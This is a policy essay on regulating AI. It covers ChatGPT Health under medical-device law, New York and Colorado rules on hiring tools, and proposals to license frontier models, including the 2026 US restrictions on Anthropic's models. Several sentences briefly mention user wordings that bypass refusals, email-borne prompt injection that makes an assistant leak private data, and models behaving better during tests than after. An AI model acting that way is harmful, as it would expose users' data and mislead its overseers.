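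On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company suggests using it to understand recent test results, prepare for an appointment or plan a diet.

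In the announcement, OpenAI also estimates from its own analysis of conversations that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. That number includes people who want an exercise routine, so it does not measure how many are seeking a diagnosis.

Under EU law, explaining one person's blood test seems closer to what the Philips program did than to what a digital library does, so ChatGPT Health might well meet the medical function condition. Its purpose is harder to judge. The disclaimer favours OpenAI, but promotional material also counts, and according to the Australian magazine Information Age, the marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. EU law lists the alleviation of disease among the medical purposes. The court dismissed the wristband maker's claim about medication errors as background, but OpenAI could not easily dismiss these examples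 in the same way, because they show people using the product. The question did not arise at launch, when OpenAI offered the service only outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

Martin and Peile think the answer is clear in the United States. They argue that OpenAI knows people bring medical problems to ChatGPT, and that if it built a health product without barriers to diagnosis, that omission is part of the design and therefore evidence of intended use. They also distinguish ChatGPT Health from a medical website because it adapts its answers to the user's records and so seems more reliable than it may be.

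Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for chatbots in general, because the company invites people to upload their medical records rather than just letting them ask about their health. But if knowing about medical use and not preventing it were enough by themselves, the FDA would have to treat nearly every popular chatbot as a medical device, and perhaps search engines too.

### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

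The FDA moved in the other direction the day before OpenAI's launch, issuing revised guidance on decision-support software and on low-risk wellness products, which it does not intend to regulate as devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) says the agency did so without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the guidance would cut unnecessary regulation. MeriTalk reported that he told Fox Business "we're not going to outrun that lion" when discussing tools that simply provide information "like ChatGPT or Google". The agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns.

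The change was smaller than this suggests. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes that the FDA kept its oversight of software that replaces clinical judgement or influences time-critical care. Lawyers at Covington (2026) also did not see the change as a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper, which is not guidance and changes no policy, proposes to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. RAPS, a membership organisation for regulatory affairs professionals, reports that the FDA is also considering competence tests loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. These could suit a tool with many uses better than a test for one disease. But as the law firm Katten explains,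 the paper covers only products that already meet the legal definition of a device, so it does not settle whether a chatbot with a disclaimer is one.

In their responses, organisations representing health-care providers say that developers, not doctors, should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are better placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the proposed way of judging risk but wants tools outside the statutory definition to stay outside it. MedTech Dive reported in the autumn that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

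European lawmakers have so far kept the purpose test, and the European Commission's (2025) proposed changes to medical-device law still describe a device as something the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a research review, finds that existing language models would probably not meet the requirements for devices. EU and UK regulators both expect a manufacturer to demonstrate safety and to assess and validate each update. This would be demanding for a chatbot company that replaces its model several times a year.

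### Loophole or sensible limit

Critics of the purpose test can point out that many people use chatbots for their health despite the disclaimers. ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI bases the ranking on the judgement of engineers, clinicians and other specialists, so it does not measure how often chatbots injure people. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) cites documented harms, including suicides, to argue that language models that perform the functions of therapy should be regulated as medical devices. On this view, regulators should give more weight to a product's function than to its maker's description of it.

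Defenders of the test can reply that people have always looked up their symptoms, and that nobody certifies a medical encyclopedia as a device. If ChatGPT were regulated as a medical device, OpenAI might have to show that it was safe for every condition a user could mention, or block medical questions. Blocking them would be cheaper, but it would leave many people without advice rather than improve the advice they get.

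Medical-device status also guarantees less than critics may hope. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes an analysis of 1,357 AI-based devices cleared by the FDA up to December 2025. Researchers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health. Many manufacturers needed only to show their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the EU, *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds that a language model's general capabilities conflict with the established approach to managing a device's risks, even when a provider has adapted the model to one medical task.

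The case for calling these products a loophole is strongest when a chatbot interprets an individual's records, because the CJEU treated similar work by Philips as medical. But ChatGPT Health stores health conversations separately and encrypts them with extra protections, and OpenAI excludes them from model training. If regulators treated only the dedicated product as a device, OpenAI could withdraw it, and its users could take the same questions to the ordinary chatbot without those protections.

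A legislature could avoid this by regulating any software that gives medical advice about a particular person, whatever its declared purpose. The EU's ban on nudification systems already works similarly. But advice becomes personal as soon as a user types in their own symptoms, so the rule would cover almost every general-purpose chatbot that answered them. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead authorise language models for "generalized" decision support, or approve the company rather than each device. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such broad uses.

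## Hiring software as a test of duties on deployers

Under EU law, the company that sells a chatbot largely decides what the chatbot is for. Lawmakers in New York City and Colorado instead based duties on what an employer does with a hiring tool, so the seller's description matters much less. But the employer has to judge whether the law covers its use of the tool, and it has a reason to conclude that the law does not.

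### What New York City requires

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a compilation of the law and its rules, defines the "automated employment decision tools" it covers. These tools use techniques such as machine learning to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. The definition includes tools used to screen applicants, even if a person makes the final choice, but excludes software that only transcribes an interview.

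Before using such a tool, the employer must make sure an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979, where 1 means equal rates. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

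The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the law does not require the employer to offer one.

Local Law 144 requires no specific action after a bad audit result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). This applies even to results like the one in another of the city's examples, where a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of only 0.58 for white applicants. The required audit also does not cover age, so it would not reveal a pattern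 like the one alleged at iTutorGroup, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The city's rules give "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. The law covers an employer only if it does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
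- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose the employer with two hundred warehouse applications is in New York, and its recruiter interviews whichever ten people the office chatbot ranks highest. Because the recruiter relies solely on the ranking, Local Law 144 probably requires the employer to have an audit and provide a notice, even if the chatbot's maker never mentioned recruitment. The law therefore avoids the EU's difficulty over who set the chatbot's purpose.

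If the employer adopts a policy that gives equal weight to the chatbot's score, warehouse experience and availability for night shifts, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so on paper the employer has no duties. A busy recruiter might still read only the ten highest-ranked applications. That would count as relying solely on the ranking, but applicants could not find out, and the city could find out only by examining how the recruiter works.

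### What the published audits and notices show

Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in the first months of enforcement in *Null Compliance*. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added major internship providers and the employers found in an earlier search for published audits. Excluding businesses far from New York left 511 employers, from which they drew a random sample of 391.

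In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
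| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ for warehouse work. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, might have been waiting for an auditor, or might have been hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a violation rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

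Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, though some may not have used the hiring tools it covers. Another said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so an employer might prefer to risk the city's fines. These are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. The researchers put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year,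 but a discrimination case could cost much more.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The city relied on complaints, but its complaint system often failed. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports 12 test calls and only two genuine complaints in two years. The city's guidance asks people to give the name and type of the tool and explain the suspected violation, details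 that an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

The department also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own review procedures or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

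### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's legislators passed a much broader law, the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems used for consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending and health care. It required both developers and deployers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers' duties would have included managing risks and carrying out impact assessments.

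Polis signed the bill despite doubts, warning of a "complex compliance regime." Many technology companies objected to the cost, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's note, reports fears that businesses would avoid the state. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block the law. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, and the Trump administration was also challenging state AI laws.

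On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, before any of the original law's duties had taken effect. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the old one had been "pretty aggressive". The replacement drops the requirements that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and carry out impact assessments. Other discrimination laws still apply.

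The replacement statute mostly gives applicants rights to information and review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that an employer must tell applicants when it uses a covered tool. If it rejects someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision.

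These duties apply if the tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Giving a chatbot's score one-third of the weight might exempt an employer in New York, but it probably would not in Colorado. The chatbot's maker could still avoid a developer's duties if it did not actually know about this use.

As of early December 2026, neither Colorado law is in operation. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Under a court order in the xAI case, he cannot open investigations under either law until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the order remains in force in January, employers will have duties under the replacement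 law that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

Colorado therefore offers no evidence on whether a broad law of this kind reduces discrimination, but it does show how hard such a law can be to keep. Opponents objected mainly to the cost and complexity of the duties, and legislators responded by removing the most demanding ones while keeping the rule that duties depend on how a company uses a tool.

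### Bad drafting or a bad design

New York's legislators could fix several of these problems and still regulate hiring tools by their use. They could cover any score that affects a decision, raise the fines and prohibit tools with very unequal results. Under the existing law, the city could also have found more of the 17 potential problems without working out which other employers the law covered, because those problems were in audits that employers had published.

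Self-classification is harder to fix, because it follows from basing duties on how an employer uses a tool. The city can see that a company bought ranking software, but not how much a recruiter relied on it. Colorado's broader wording would cover more employers, but each would still be the first to judge whether the law covered its own decisions. Wright and colleagues point out that someone could apply to two employers that use the same tool and be protected by an audit at only one.

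The EU's approach largely avoids this problem for dedicated hiring software, because a tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk no matter how much weight a recruiter gives it. The provider's sales materials are also easier to check than thousands of recruiters' habits. But that approach can miss a general chatbot, which New York's law can cover.

Companies can also misclassify themselves under model-level rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may keep models just below a training-compute threshold. But by their count, only five to ten American companies develop the most advanced models, so a regulator could question all of them. It could not question every employer in New York, so self-classification is a bigger problem for rules on deployers.

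### What registration, inspection and liability could repair

Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on the system's purpose. The law could cover any tool that produces a simple score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about its use. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by changing the weights in a policy document, but they would have to audit tools that hardly affect their decisions.

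Colorado's attorney general has proposed a less drastic solution in draft rules for the new law. A tool's output would be presumed to have influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information.

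Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who happens to agree with an accurate tool would indeed trigger it, but only the employer has records of what the recruiter read, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for them. The Chamber would prefer a test based on factors such as the reviewer's authority and independent review. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January, go further in that direction. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they do not cover a tool if a person who understands its output considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer could easily write such a process into its policy without giving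 recruiters time to follow it.

Registration would show which employers have classified themselves as exempt. Wright and colleagues propose a common repository for audits, and the city could also require employers that use scoring tools to register any such claim and give their reasons. The EU already requires something similar of providers that claim certain exemptions. A register would still depend on honest reporting, which New York has struggled to get even from its own agencies. City & State (2026) describes a state Comptroller's report that discusses the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools.

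Inspectors could check these claims by asking software vendors for customer lists and comparing them with the register. They could then watch recruiters work, or examine records of which applications the recruiters opened. Chatbots would be harder to trace because a vendor's customer list would not show which employers used one for hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave open how auditors should access a tool and interpret the evidence, so inspectors would also need standards for judging audits.

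Higher fines would discourage employers from falsely claiming an exemption, but only if someone might check the claim. Employers would also be more willing to publish bad audit results if publishing gave them some legal protection while they corrected the problem. That protection would have to be limited, or employers could use published audits to avoid responsibility for discrimination.

Neither New York's law nor Colorado's replacement lets applicants sue to enforce its requirements, although they can still sue under discrimination law. In discrimination cases, Colorado will divide liability between developer and employer according to fault, and will void contract terms that shift it. This gives developers a reason to test their tools, but they are generally not liable when an employer uses a product outside its intended or documented use. A chatbot company could therefore leave the employer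 liable by excluding recruitment in its documentation.

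## What licensing or banning general-purpose models would involve

Under New York's hiring law, each employer decides whether the law applies to it. A licensing scheme for AI models would take that decision away from companies. A developer would need an official's permission before training or releasing a powerful model, and nobody would need to establish the model's purpose.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) reports that he wanted the government to set up an agency that would license AI projects once their capabilities passed a set level, with the power to revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who testified beside him, proposed a regulator modelled on the FDA.

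### The 2023 case for starting with the model

That summer, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the reasoning behind such proposals. Some of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which a licence might protect from smaller competitors. The paper dealt with highly capable general-purpose models that could severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its authors did not think the models of 2023 could do this, but they expected later ones might, for three reasons.

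One argument for licensing general-purpose models is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Skills such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi have seemed to emerge suddenly, though some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. Users also found, after release, that a model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step. A regulator that supervised only hospitals, banks and other sensitive users could therefore miss a danger that nobody knew about when the model went on sale.

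Developers also struggle to secure a model once people are using it. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private data to the attacker.

Finally, capabilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was far cheaper. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model's parameters in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although the result did not match ChatGPT.

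If all three points hold, a rule that applies only when somebody uses a model for a sensitive purpose may come too late. The argument depended on capabilities that did not yet exist, but models now look much closer to having the hacking capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their security flaws first.

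### From application to withdrawal

Under the kind of licensing scheme that Anderljung and colleagues describe, a company that wants to train a general-purpose model and sell access to it would first have to find out whether the model needs a licence. They suggest training compute as an initial test and mention a threshold of 10^26 operations, probably more than any developer had used in a training run by 2023. A company planning a larger run might need one licence to train the model and another to release it.

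An application to train a model could not include test results, because the model would not exist yet. The company would instead have to provide information such as how it guards against theft, how it records safety incidents and what risks it expects from the training run. Requiring approval this early would matter because thieves could take a model before its release, and developers often use unreleased models themselves. A few American rules already work this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

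To get permission to release a finished model, the company would submit evidence including tests for dangerous capabilities, an assessment of how reliably it can control the model, and the findings of outside experts. The agency could allow an unrestricted release, require safeguards such as training the model further to refuse risky requests, or block the release.

The paper does not say which agency should make these judgements. It warns that officials who know much less than the companies may end up serving the industry's interests, and suggests precautions such as a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they supervised.

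A licence would also require the company to keep monitoring how people used the model, report serious accidents, and repeat its risk assessment if somebody discovered an important new ability. If the company broke these conditions, the agency could revoke the licence, as European supervisors can with a bank. Revocation would work well for a model on the company's own servers, since the company could switch it off, but would do little about a model whose parameters anyone could already have downloaded. The agency would therefore need to decide before the first release whether to allow open publication.

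Anderljung and colleagues wanted to require licences only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate. They also wanted governments to develop safety standards first, because in 2023 there was no reliable set of tests for an agency to apply.

In the Brookings commentary, Tom Wheeler doubts that a licence would keep serving the public. As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, he oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters' licences required them to meet expectations about fairness and diversity of voices, which the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop. He also compares freely available AI models to pirate radio. His staff once traced an illegal station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. A person running a modified model at home would be harder to find because the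 model emits no signal.

A model licence would not replace the rules on hiring. A licensing agency might establish that an office chatbot could not help anyone build a weapon, but it would have no particular reason to check whether the chatbot gave low scores to job applicants returning from maternity leave. Anderljung and colleagues accept this and present frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of AI policies.

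### Why drug approval is a poor template

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether the FDA's system for medicines would suit frontier models. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm can go on to the next stage.

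Each power strengthens the other. A drug company follows the FDA's testing methods because it cannot sell a drug without acceptable results. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because most of its future profit depends on drugs the agency has yet to approve.

The FDA's drug approval system relies on features of the drug industry that took decades to develop. The regulated product is a particular molecule, and the FDA knows which company is testing it. Doctors know many of the ways a drug can injure people, such as by damaging the liver, and trials with enough patients can show how often these injuries occur. A company would find it hard to develop and sell a new drug secretly, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments.

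Frontier AI lacks several of these features. A customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. The regulator would have to decide when a modified model counted as a new product. It would also have trouble combining evidence, because a thousand companies that have each modified a model may be providing data on a thousand different products, whereas a thousand patients who take the same drug provide data on one molecule.

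The risks are also harder to measure. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a probability, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the testers can only try what they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

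Somebody could still steal a model that fails its test, or use it inside the company, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Blocking only the model's release would leave those risks in place, which supports Anderljung and colleagues' case for a separate training licence.

Supervision would need many more people than AI regulators now have. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff. Even the FDA has trouble supervising products once they are on sale. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

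Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962, by which time the science of clinical trials had improved. AI regulators could similarly start with registration, incident reports and common testing methods, then add a veto once they understood the risks better. Large training runs could also be easier to detect than secret drug research, because they need huge data centres whose operators would notice them.

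The weakness of this gradual approach, as the paper acknowledges, is that a catastrophe might happen before anyone had learned enough. The paper's comparison is also a stronger argument against copying the FDA than against licensing in general. Nuclear regulators approve reactors without large samples of accidents to study, but they can rely on well-understood physics. Nobody yet understands the inner workings of a large language model nearly as well.

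### Choosing what triggers a licence

If training some models requires a licence, developers must be able to tell before training begins whether theirs needs one. Training compute is a workable test because developers plan it in advance, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. This helps explain why California's vetoed SB 1047 relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the bill would not have required a licence.

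Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that, by July 2025, thresholds of this kind were already missing some models that might have dangerous capabilities. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI also made a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below California's threshold.

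Engineers often estimate the operations in pre-training by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A Microsoft paper includes an estimate of about 100 billion parameters for o1-mini, though the figure may be wrong. A model of that size would need around 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3 models.

Models like o1 also perform better when they use more computing power on each question, so a company could improve a model's performance after training without adding to its training compute. It could also run dozens of small models together on one task. Each might fall below the threshold, even though the group could be more dangerous than a single large model above it.

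Measuring training compute is becoming harder as well. Pre-training once accounted for roughly 99% of it, but by 2025 observers put the share for later stages at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a legislature would have to answer:

- If one model writes practice problems for training another, does the computing used to write them count?
- If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
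- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later computing count as training?
- If a regulated model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the threshold, does the successor need a licence too?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but they would have to revise the answers often, and different states might choose different ones. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will also eventually train models above any fixed computing threshold, and regulators would then spend their time on models far from the frontier.

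Regulating dangerous capabilities directly would avoid the need for a proxy such as compute. But if developers came under the law by finding a dangerous capability, they would have a reason not to look for one. The European Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold, which could cover a model like o1-mini, but only after officials had noticed and assessed it.

### Regulating the company

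Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulation cover developers based on how much they spend, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators to follow.

This would also avoid the need for a legal definition of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a rule requiring a report on every new model would have to specify which adjustments mattered. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, wherever it found them. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions that seemed likely to increase the risk.

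A company-wide rule can cover dangers from several models used together. For example, a developer might have a powerful model that can act on its own but has little knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker one trained on unpublished data about them. Each might pass if tested separately, but the powerful model could use the weaker one's knowledge. The rule would also apply to models the company never releases, which the EU's duties may not cover.

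A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries so that each stays below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They worry more about dangerous capabilities becoming cheap. A small company that adapted a published model to design pathogens would spend far less than $1 billion, so the rule would not apply to it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

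The proposal to select companies for regulation, instead of using a compute threshold, leaves open how strict the rules should be. They could range from a requirement to publish safety information to the constant inspections and operating licences of a nuclear power station, and the proposal does not endorse any point in that range. A government could therefore regulate by company and also require a licence.

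### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". This designation therefore depends on a measured capability, and developers may not be able to see how officials measure it.

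Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

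CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that the administration briefly considered licensing and then decided against it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) likewise says that section 3(c) of the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing the paper with Ramakrishnan and has since left, disagreed, warning on X that the order was preparing the infrastructure for a licensing regime.

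Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

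Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June 2026, Ball said that events had proved him right. He called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence.

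Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Under the official letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or transfer them within a country (quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

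Ball was right about the effect, but Commerce imposed the restriction under export control law rather than the order, and section 3(c) does not limit that law. Anthropic legally faced a licence requirement for foreign access, but the result was closer to a temporary ban because the company shut the models down for Americans as well. OpenAI received a request, though it might not have felt free to refuse just after a competitor had lost its newest product.

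The episode shows that the US government can stop the release of a model within a day if a single American company controls it. But it is a poor example of licensing. Under the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues describe, a developer would know the safety standards before applying and could prepare evidence that it met them. Anthropic learned of the restriction after releasing its model and had to negotiate to have it lifted. According to the company blog SmarterX, Ball proposes regulating the companies, with government-certified auditors checking each one against its own published safety framework.

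### Amodei's plan for a power to block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stronger controls just before the government restricted his company's models. In *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Bhutia quotes him comparing frontier models to aeroplanes and arguing that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards. But by June 2026, Altman opposed the kind of approval he had once recommended to the Senate.

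Amodei's more detailed proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

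The assessments and outside testing are duties, but the power to block training would amount to a licence if developers had to wait for government approval each time. If they could start unless officials objected, the power would be more like the European Commission's authority to restrict a model. The waiting period is a short ban on one use of a model, but whether it applies depends on how capable the model is.

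David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Wheeler had objected to Altman's proposal on similar grounds, since established companies can afford to meet requirements that keep smaller ones out. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading AI company is asking for the rules, but it is not evidence that the rules would be bad for safety. A high spending threshold would also exempt most start-ups.

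### A ban and the problem of defining it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

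One way to compare the bill with the other measures is to ask what a developer could do if officials took no further action.

| Measure | If officials take no further action | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme that Anderljung and colleagues describe | The developer must wait | Licence |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer can release the model | Neither: voluntary testing |
| Commerce's directive to Anthropic | Foreign nationals stay without access | Export licence, with the effect of a temporary ban |
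| The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | OpenAI decides whether to comply | Neither in law |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger | This depends on the duties that lawmakers attach | Neither by itself |
| Amodei's power to block training | This depends on whether training needs prior approval | Licence or a power to intervene |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The prohibited systems remain unlawful | Ban |

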